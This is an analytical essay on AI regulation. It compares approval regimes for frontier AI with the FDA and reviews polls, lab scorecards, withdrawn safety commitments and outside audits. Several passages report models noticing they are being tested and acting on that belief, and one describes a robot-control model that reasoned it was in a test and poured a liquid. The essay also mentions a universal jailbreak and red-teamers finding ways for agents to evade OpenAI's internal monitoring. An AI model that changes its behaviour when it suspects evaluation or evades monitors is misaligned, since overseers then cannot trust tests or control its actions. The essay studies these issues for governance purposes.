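AI regulators oversee only a handful of frontier labs, so they could never gather a sample of hundreds of firms, but they could sample each lab's claims. A lab makes many specific statements about its models, such as the result of a dangerous-capability test or the date a safeguard went live, and a regulator could pick some at random and check them. That would give the European Commission, for example, a basis for deciding how much lighter its supervision should be for firms that sign its code of practice. It would work only where the regulator can see the original records,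 because a lab that chooses which claims to open up for checking will naturally choose the true ones.

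## Where the comparison between drugs and AI holds and fails

People who want governments to control AI often point to the FDA. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Three months earlier, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, had said "There will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

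The FDA earned its reputation by judging drugs, and an AI agency can earn one the same way only if AI models resemble drugs in the ways that mattered. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter, the FDA's historian, and Ezell (2024) list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. They conclude that frontier AI did not yet meet several of them but might later, as the industry and the science of testing change.

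### An identifiable product

A drug regulator approves a molecule, and patients take the same molecule that doctors tested, so reviewers can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Frontier models in 2024 were not fixed in this way. A developer or customer could fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or build it into software that let it use tools, and either change could make it more dangerous. A regulator would have had to decide which changes created a new product and whether an accident with one version was evidence about the others.

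Later research makes the problem look worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. It recommends that developers publish both scores and test models in all the setups they expect people to use. This is sensible, but customers will keep inventing new setups after release.

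One option is to regulate particular uses of AI. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology firms, concludes that FDA methods suit a specific application better than the general model it is built on, because nobody can list all of a general model's uses in advance. A regulator could ask whether a hiring tool works and whom it harms, much as the FDA asks about a drug for one disease. But regulating only particular uses would miss dangers that involve no approved application, such as criminals misusing a general chatbot.

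### Identifiable firms

Drug development is expensive, and a firm that wants a patent has to claim its molecule, so regulators usually know who is developing what. Regulation also makes firms easier to monitor because it leads them to set up compliance departments that keep records and answer regulators' questions.

Frontier AI came fairly close to meeting this condition in 2024. A few well-known companies built the leading models, and the rising cost of training kept their number small. Carpenter and Ezell worried more about the companies that build products on other firms' models. These companies make important safety decisions, such as how closely to monitor users, without seeing how the developer trained or tested the model. Doctors hold the equivalent position in medicine, but they are licensed and can lose their careers for reckless prescribing.

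### Tests that measure known harms

Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have learned over decades how to detect the damage and how bad it can get. Phased trials then show how often a new drug causes it. Carpenter and Ezell thought the lack of similar knowledge about catastrophic AI risks was perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation. Nobody could attach reliable probabilities to some of the harms, and there were probably others that nobody had thought of. Developers relied heavily on red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, but attackers mostly try what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compared this with the stress tests that American regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices.

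*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that what a clean test proves depends on how common the harm is and how many prompts the testers try. If a model responds harmfully to a fraction p of prompts, the chance of n clean responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a harm rate of 1%, 520 clean responses would occur only about 0.5% of the time, so that result is strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. If the rate is one in a million, 520 clean responses are almost certain, and testers would need about three million clean responses to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. Existing tests can therefore support claims about common harms, but they provide very little evidence about the rare disasters that lead people to demand approval regulation.

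Unlike drugs, AI models may also react to being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. It also cites work by OpenAI in which training reduced hidden misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the test.

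Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. The researchers saw no systematic effect of such mentions on outcomes, and the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a test, decided that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it, although it had also considered that refusing might be correct.

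The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses. AI therefore still falls well short of drugs on this condition, although testers understand the gap between testing and use much better than they did in 2024.

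### Tests and development that outsiders can observe

A drug firm has to register a new drug with the FDA before testing it on people. Hospitals, statisticians and funders take part in the trials, which makes them hard to hide, and the agency sees the results at about the same time as the firm. But the system has gaps. The FDA required 85 follow-up studies of the drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later the firms had completed only 26.

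In 2024 AI developers disclosed their tests inconsistently and may not have documented some of them at all. Governments had no AI oversight staff comparable to the 60,000 bank examiners that American agencies employ. Developers have since become more open about the models they sell. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that every major lab publishes a safety framework and releases each model with a "system card" describing its limits and failures. He adds that nobody independent checks whether the labs followed the procedures they describe.

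Outsiders can see much less of the models that labs use internally. An unapproved drug does little harm on a shelf, but a lab can use an unreleased model to write its software, run its research and train the next model, and thieves could use a stolen copy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting such use, although the EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model to develop or test others. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem: regulators need information to oversee internal models but can only compel firms to provide it through oversight. Some proposals would make labs test a model before using it to build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would decide that a model was safe enough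 for that work.

Requiring approval before sale is a weaker control for AI than for drugs, because a drug firm earns almost nothing from a molecule until the FDA lets it sell, while a lab can benefit from a model it never releases.

### Unapproved activity that the regulator can stop

Few American patients can get an unapproved drug through ordinary channels, because doctors would be reluctant to prescribe it and insurers would not pay for it. Police also pursue illegal manufacturers. Some activity, such as the sale of dietary supplements, escapes the drug approval system, but most of the market does not.

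Open-weight release has no real parallel in medicine. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with enough computing power can then run it or remove its safeguards. Unlike an illegal drug, a released model can be copied without a factory. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky admits that such models would be nearly impossible to regulate, but argues that only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced ones. That helps only if all of those companies answer to a regulator that will act. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was among the open-weight models that researchers could test by November 2026, and no American agency could have stopped its release in China or recalled the copies.

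Carpenter and Ezell put some hope in tracking computing power, since training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide. But a fixed threshold that caught every dangerous model this year might soon miss smaller ones. Salvador notes in *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for approval regulation, that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outscored the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

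### What an AI tester can point to

An agency can earn a reputation for competence only if its tests predict harm and outsiders can see whether it was right. The FDA had a visible success with thalidomide because the birth defects abroad showed Americans what Kelsey's delay had spared them. AI testers will seldom get such a clear comparison. If every country delays a dangerous model, nobody finds out what it would have done.

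AI testers do have some achievements. According to Gadinis, the UK AISI received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request) and published the result. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four labs. The jailbreak is good evidence of the institute's skill because OpenAI could reproduce it. But it does not show that the institute can predict harm, because a model may cause little damage despite a known jailbreak, or a great deal without one.

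A tester that finds nothing gets little credit. If the model then causes no trouble, the public cannot tell whether the tests were good or the model would have been safe anyway. This gives testing bodies a reason to look for faults that make news, even when less newsworthy ones do more harm.

Published forecasts would be a better basis for a reputation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how to make them. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the users' identities, and have the new model write the next response. The share of bad responses is the predicted rate of misbehaviour. After release, anyone with access to the new model's conversations can compare the prediction with the actual rate. An agency that did this for ten models would have a record that scientists could score, as they score weather forecasts.

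Labs own the best data. The researchers also tried a public collection of conversations and found it a useful starting point, but no substitute for a lab's own records. Without a legal right to those records, an agency could build its reputation only with help from the firms it judges. Past conversations are also a poor guide to uses that only a more capable model makes possible.

### The firm that has to come back

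Drug patents expire, so the newest drugs earn the most, and even a rich firm soon needs another approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives firms a strong reason to behave well, because a firm that reviewers think well of has a better chance of approval and a shorter expected wait. The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA can refuse future products, which frightens firms more than the fines that large technology companies treat as a business expense.

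AI labs seem to have an even stronger incentive than drug companies to disclose bad test results, because they return to the regulator much more often. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 by May 2026, and by November researchers were testing its Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose a firm gains 10 by hiding a bad result, but distrust adds a cost of 2 to every later approval if the regulator finds out. A firm that is caught then loses overall if it seeks more than five later approvals.

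| Firm | Approvals a year | Years it looks ahead | Loss if caught | Chance of being caught that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug firm | 1 | 10 | 20 | Over 50% |
| AI lab | 4 | 10 | 80 | Over 12.5% |
| AI lab that expects the race to be decided within a year | 4 | 1 | 8 | None is enough |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on how far ahead a lab looks. Salvador blames much of the pressure to cut corners on the enormous reward companies expect for being first to build economically valuable general AI. A lab that expects such a reward has little reason to protect its reputation with the regulator for the sake of later approvals, at the very time when the regulator most needs it to be honest.

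Frequent releases also give an AI regulator less time to learn. It may approve two successors to a model before it discovers what was wrong with the first, whereas a drug stays on the market for years while evidence about it accumulates. A lab's incentive to keep the regulator's goodwill also depends on the regulator's power to block a release. Where testing is voluntary, as it is for UK AISI, the tester instead needs the lab's goodwill to see the next model.

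Some evidence suggests that labs respond to a veto. Gadinis reports that Anthropic limited its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and widened access in July, after the federal government had signed off. But by then the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, which amounted to a licensing system without a statute. The episode is therefore better evidence that labs comply when forced than that they act to protect their reputations.

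### The case for approval regulation

*Certified Safe* offers the most detailed plan. Salvador models it mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft, and it has one gate before training and another before release.

1. A lab that plans to train a model above a computing threshold applies for permission, and shows how it will keep the model secure from thieves.
2. During training, the regulator and the lab agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one.
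3. After training, the lab runs the experiments. The regulator repeats a sample of them, with full access to the model.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating where and how the lab may use it. Any other use is illegal.
5. After release, the lab reports incidents, and the regulator can inspect it and suspend the certificate.

Salvador argues that these stages match the way labs already work, and that a regulator would have few models to review because few companies can afford to train them. A veto would also make labs share what they know about their models' dangers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that an American system of this kind would be legally sound.

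The FAA's record is weaker support than Salvador suggests. He credits the FAA with keeping deaths on American airlines to two between 2010 and 2024, but that figure excludes the two 737 MAX crashes abroad. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX after Boeing's pilots misled the agency. A lab could similarly deceive an AI regulator that relied on the lab's own experiments, and Salvador lists fraudulent results among the problems he cannot confidently grade.

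The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but several of the lessons it draws from the FDA favour requiring approval before sale. The FDA is most powerful just before a drug goes on sale and has much less success afterwards. Its demand for evidence also produced much of what scientists know about drugs, since firms had little reason to study their products until they had to. The institute thinks AI firms need the same push to show benefits as well as dangers, because no one can weigh a risk against an unmeasured benefit. It also notes that doctors and insurers act as a second check on drugs, as Medicare did with aducanumab, and that few AI buyers can do the same.

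### The case against

Krishnan objected that a central agency would slow AI progress by making labs hire lawyers before they could release anything. The record of drug development gives this some support. Javorsky, who favours an FDA for AI, reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She blames much of the decline on regulators' fear of approving a bad drug, though she accepts that firms also made the easiest discoveries first.

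Supporters reply that approval could be phased in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first only notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission. Labs already assess the risks of such expensive projects, so sharing the results should take little extra work. This answers the complaint about paperwork, but delay would remain a problem. Drug trials can take a decade, and an AI model may be out of date within months, so any approval process that labs would accept would have to rely on much less evidence than the FDA requires.

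Critics also fear that labs would move abroad. Carpenter and Ezell point to a partly reassuring precedent in Europe, where drug regulators were long laxer than the FDA but later moved towards its standards. However, a country with lax drug rules mainly endangers its own patients, while a dangerous AI model built in a country with lax rules can be used anywhere.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so the president could fire the head of an AI regulator at will. He would prefer an independent board to write standards and auditors to check that labs meet them, as in accounting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses another alternative to the FDA, an industry-funded body modelled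 on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

The FDA has always been part of the executive branch and built its reputation there, which partly answers Gadinis. But the presidential pressure of 2020 and the upheaval since 2025 show how quickly a White House can damage such an agency. Auditors would be harder for a president to control, but they could not stop a release, and the labs' fees might influence them.

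The objection Salvador takes most seriously is that nobody knows which requirements AI models should have to meet. He rates this a "deep" problem that could defeat approval regulation unless much more research is done. A regulator that certified models against an incomplete list of requirements would be vouching for products it did not understand, and the first disaster would ruin its reputation.

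### Staff, secrecy and time

An AI agency also has to build its reputation while labs outbid it for staff. In figures from 2019 and 2020 that Salvador cites, about 15% of Americans worked in government, but only 9% of people with doctorates and 5% of those with doctorates in AI did. The FAA has more than 1,400 people certifying aircraft. Salvador argues that the staffing problem is manageable because an AI agency would review few models at once, could hire academics for single projects, and would see every lab's results, which no lab can. He also suggests accepting automated tests from trusted developers, but that is a form of delegation and has the weakness that the Boeing case exposed.

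The FDA had few reviewers when it held up thalidomide, so a small staff does not necessarily prevent effective oversight. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, could withhold approval because Merrell, the company applying to sell the drug, had not proved it safe. She did not have to prove it dangerous. An AI tester without a veto has to find the fault itself, which is harder and takes the skills that labs pay most for. Approval power would therefore give an AI agency more leverage over labs and reduce its need for scarce experts.

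Secrecy makes it harder for an AI regulator to build a public reputation than it was for a drug regulator. If testers find that a model helps people make a biological weapon, publishing the details could help an attacker. Salvador counts an agency's private store of results as an advantage over the labs, but unpublished results don't improve its public reputation. Security officials may come to admire the agency's work while scientists and voters have to take it on trust. An agency could reduce the problem by publishing how many faults it found and how many the lab fixed, without describing them.

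Time may be the hardest constraint. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that it depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics that the FDA did not control. Even Gadinis's accounting model took decades, as the profession set up its international standards body in 1973 and separated it from the industry only in 2001. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter rules first, but concede that a severe enough disaster in the meantime might be hard to recover from.

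A young agency can rely on the reputations of established institutions while it earns its own, as the FDA did with the American Medical Association and the National Academy of Sciences. The US Commerce Department's AI testing unit has a similar advantage because it belongs to NIST, whose measurements scientists already trust. It could lose that advantage quickly if scientists came to believe the White House was deciding what it tests or publishes.

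## Surveys, scorecards and reviews of the AI labs

An AI agency that hopes to earn trust must also decide how far to trust the labs. It could look at opinion polls, scorecards, reports by outside reviewers and statements by departing staff. The labs supply much of this evidence, so a lab may have a good reputation because it presents itself well.

### What the public thinks of labs and governments

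Most Americans have little confidence in AI companies, and even fewer trust the government to regulate them. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. They asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the government to regulate it effectively. The table gives the share who answered "not too much" or none. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

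| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| Government | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |

The total for companies stayed the same only because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. Republicans won the presidency between the two surveys, and many people seem to have answered according to who was in power. Trust in the information that federal agencies publish shifted in the same way. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in it rose from 26% to 49% in two years, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

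Questions about business in general get equally poor results. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* that 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders in November 2026, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. But "businesses" includes every bank and shop that uses AI, so the answers are weak evidence of how people see the labs.

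In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide whether a model was safe. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to choose, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that 55% of adults in the median country trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with a range from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports median trust of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

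People's trust in a government to regulate AI largely follows their general opinion of it. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their own country on AI. Pew finished its interviews before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so respondents' trust in the EU could not have been based on how it supervised the labs.

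Question wording also affects survey results. In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The gap may arise because some people think better of their country than of its government, though the two surveys also used different samples.

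### Does distrust of AI firms lead to more rules?

Americans who distrust the government still want it to do more about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey of 1,330 citizens in early 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Among Democrats, the group with less confidence in the government, 77% thought it had done too little. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, yet 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. The distrust model of Aghion and colleagues predicts this combination of distrust and demand for regulation. But Democrats also tend to favour regulating business whoever is in office, so party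 loyalty could explain these figures.

People are also wary of rules the industry writes for itself. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Verasight also found that 49% wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, while 16% wanted the companies to have it. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, voters similarly preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

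None of this proves that distrust of firms creates the demand for rules. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues tested the link in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. After adjusting for age, politics, trust in government and other differences, they found that people whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher showed 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI down. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

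When the researchers also allowed for how dangerous people thought AI was, the figure fell to 0.14, and trust in companies was no longer linked to support for banning advanced AI. Perceived danger was a much stronger predictor, at 0.49 for slowing AI down and 0.59 for a ban.

The right estimate depends on why distrust of the companies and fear of AI go together, which a single survey cannot establish. If distrust makes AI look more dangerous, fear is part of how distrust leads to demand for rules, and 0.27 is closer to the truth. If some people are simply more anxious about AI, and so both fear the technology and distrust its makers, 0.14 is closer.

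Bullock and colleagues also report that people who trusted the government more were keener to slow AI down. This is doubtful evidence that a trusted regulator gets more power, because two of the three questions used to measure trust asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which people can believe without trusting them. On the one question that asked directly about trust, people who trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI down (correlation −0.28). That correlation is not adjusted for trust in AI companies, which was usually higher among the same people.

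A larger study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government made a significant difference to whether people agreed that AI requires regulation. The analysis controlled for perceived risk, which may have hidden part of any effect of trust. Agreement was also so widespread that differences in trust could have had little effect on it.

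Lundgren and Tallberg then ran an experiment on who should regulate. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. They randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or to tech firms, and applied nationally or internationally, so they could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

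Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They chose proposals that gave authority to the government only about three points more often than proposals that gave it to firms. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred the government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

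People who trusted tech firms still leaned towards government authority, but less strongly than others did, while people who trusted their government leaned towards it more strongly. Trust therefore seems to affect who people want in charge more than whether they want rules. If so, Carpenter's account is compatible with that of Aghion and colleagues.

The researchers varied who would regulate but not how the firms had behaved, so they could not test whether misconduct by a lab makes people want stricter rules for it. An experiment like Rimkutė and Mazepus's could test this by giving participants different accounts of the same lab's record.

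*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership, either between government and business or among several countries. People who considered monitoring AI more important were less likely to choose private firms. The question combined running AI with overseeing it, so the answers are only a rough guide to what kind of regulator people want.

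### Grading the promises of 2023

Scorecards measure the labs' conduct more directly. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, and nine more companies signed on later. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangers, share what they learned about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The promises were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

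Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 firms. They broke the eight promises into 30 indicators, using the promises' own wording, and searched each firm's publications up to the end of 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool. A firm scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

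OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 53%. The top six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership itself may explain part of their lead, because two of the indicators concern having a forum for sharing information.

The firms did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half. Some of the zeros are unfair, because the White House made the same demand of some firms that mostly don't build models.

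Wang and colleagues acknowledge a bigger problem, which is that the firms never agreed to publish evidence that they were keeping their word, apart from the promise on public reporting. Some also have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. A lab that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as a lab that leaves them unprotected. The researchers also ignored leaks and news reports so that the firms would control their own scores. This is fair to the firms, but it means credible evidence of a broken promise could not lower a score.

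The study measures disclosure. It cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the firms before they signed. It mainly recommends that governments write precise promises, aim them at the right firms and require evidence that the public can check.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety indexes

Companies made more precise promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen firms agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework had to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and how the firm would stay below it. The firms also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

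*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or defined when they would stop development.

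Older industries are a demanding standard for AI labs, because a firm that put a number on the worst AI risks might only be guessing. The grades are also based on a firm's written framework, and the firm could be more or less careful in practice.

Publication dates are easier to check. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in time for the February 2025 summit but missed its deadline for the final version, which appeared in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, but Google said it was keeping its commitments. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" version that millions of people could use counted as a release, a question that the vague wording of such promises leaves open.

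The best-known overall scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the winter 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They based the grades on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
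| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities.

The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and low grades help its case. But such a bias would lower every company's grade, so it would not easily explain the ranking. A single overall grade is also open to the halo problem, since a panel that admires a lab's published research may judge its governance more kindly. The same three labs did well in both the White House study and the index, but both relied heavily on documents the labs had published, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

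### Promises that labs withdrew or qualified

Several leading labs have weakened their promises since 2023, or made them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had made one of the firmest promises in its 2023 policy, which committed it to hold back any model that passed certain danger thresholds until adequate safeguards were in place, even if that meant pausing. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

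Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be no safer. It also said that its tests often did not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and that a company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models.

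| Lab | Date | What the lab's policy now allows or says | Reason or condition it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would say publicly that it was doing so |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether it follows its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | One lab's precautions do little good unless the whole field takes them |
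| Anthropic | February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause on its own | A lone pause would hand the lead to less careful developers |

In February 2025, Google also removed from its principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

The labs' reasoning has some merit. A lab that stops alone gives up influence over how the technology develops, and its competitors might hardly slow down. Withdrawing a promise is also more honest than quietly breaking it, and a regulator is worse off relying on a pledge the lab does not mean to keep than knowing the truth.

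But a promise that lapses when competitors speed up fails when the public most needs it. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, voluntary restraint prevents a campaign for regulation only if people expect it to last. Anthropic had the goodwill from a firm pledge for more than two years before dropping it, and dropping it does not undo any lighter treatment the pledge had earned.

The three labs with the best grades in the safety index all now make their promises conditional, so these changes are weak evidence about which lab is most careful and much stronger evidence about the industry as a whole. If the labs that score best will not bind themselves while their competitors are unbound, a government that wants a pause to be possible will have to bind every lab.

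### What outside reviewers found

The risk reports gave outsiders specific claims to examine. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an independent evaluator, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

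METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

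Why a risk is low matters as much as how low it is. A regulator that accepted the headline finding of low risk might conclude that Anthropic was good at controlling its models and relax its supervision of the next one. If the risk is low because the models are still limited, it may rise with every new model, and the company's record so far will be a poor guide, as the safety of Boeing's older aircraft was to the safety of the 737 MAX.

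METR reported a similar test of OpenAI two days later, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system OpenAI used to watch AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, but it has since begun to monitor all of these runs for its most capable models.

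METR judged a written argument about risk in one review and attacked a working system in the other, so the two are hard to compare and do not show which lab is safer. But both produced findings that no poll or scorecard could have, because METR saw material the labs had not published.

Labs decide whether to give such reviewers access. A lab that refuses avoids embarrassing findings, so a regulator who merely counted criticisms would reward its secrecy. METR, like UK AISI, depends on the labs' goodwill for access. Its blunt verdict on Anthropic suggests that this has not silenced it, but outsiders cannot know what it might have said with a legal right of access.

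### What insiders and scientists say

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic AI risks, reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that Coxon thought AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. Digital Market Reports, in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

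A resignation is stronger evidence than a public statement of concern, because the person gives up a well-paid job and has seen the lab from inside. But it is still one person's judgement. Satisfied staff seldom announce it, and any company with thousands of employees will have some who leave unhappy. OpenAI's reply is equally hard to assess without records of when it slowed down and why. Robinson's account would be most useful to a regulator as a lead. He knew how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, so an inspector could ask him which parts to check.

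On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A lab that loses its safety researchers finds it harder to claim that it is careful, and may have to change to win them back. But those researchers are also the most likely to notice a hidden danger and report it. If many followed Bengio's advice, the labs' public reputations would become more accurate, while regulators would have fewer informants inside the labs.

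The Center for AI Safety organised a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

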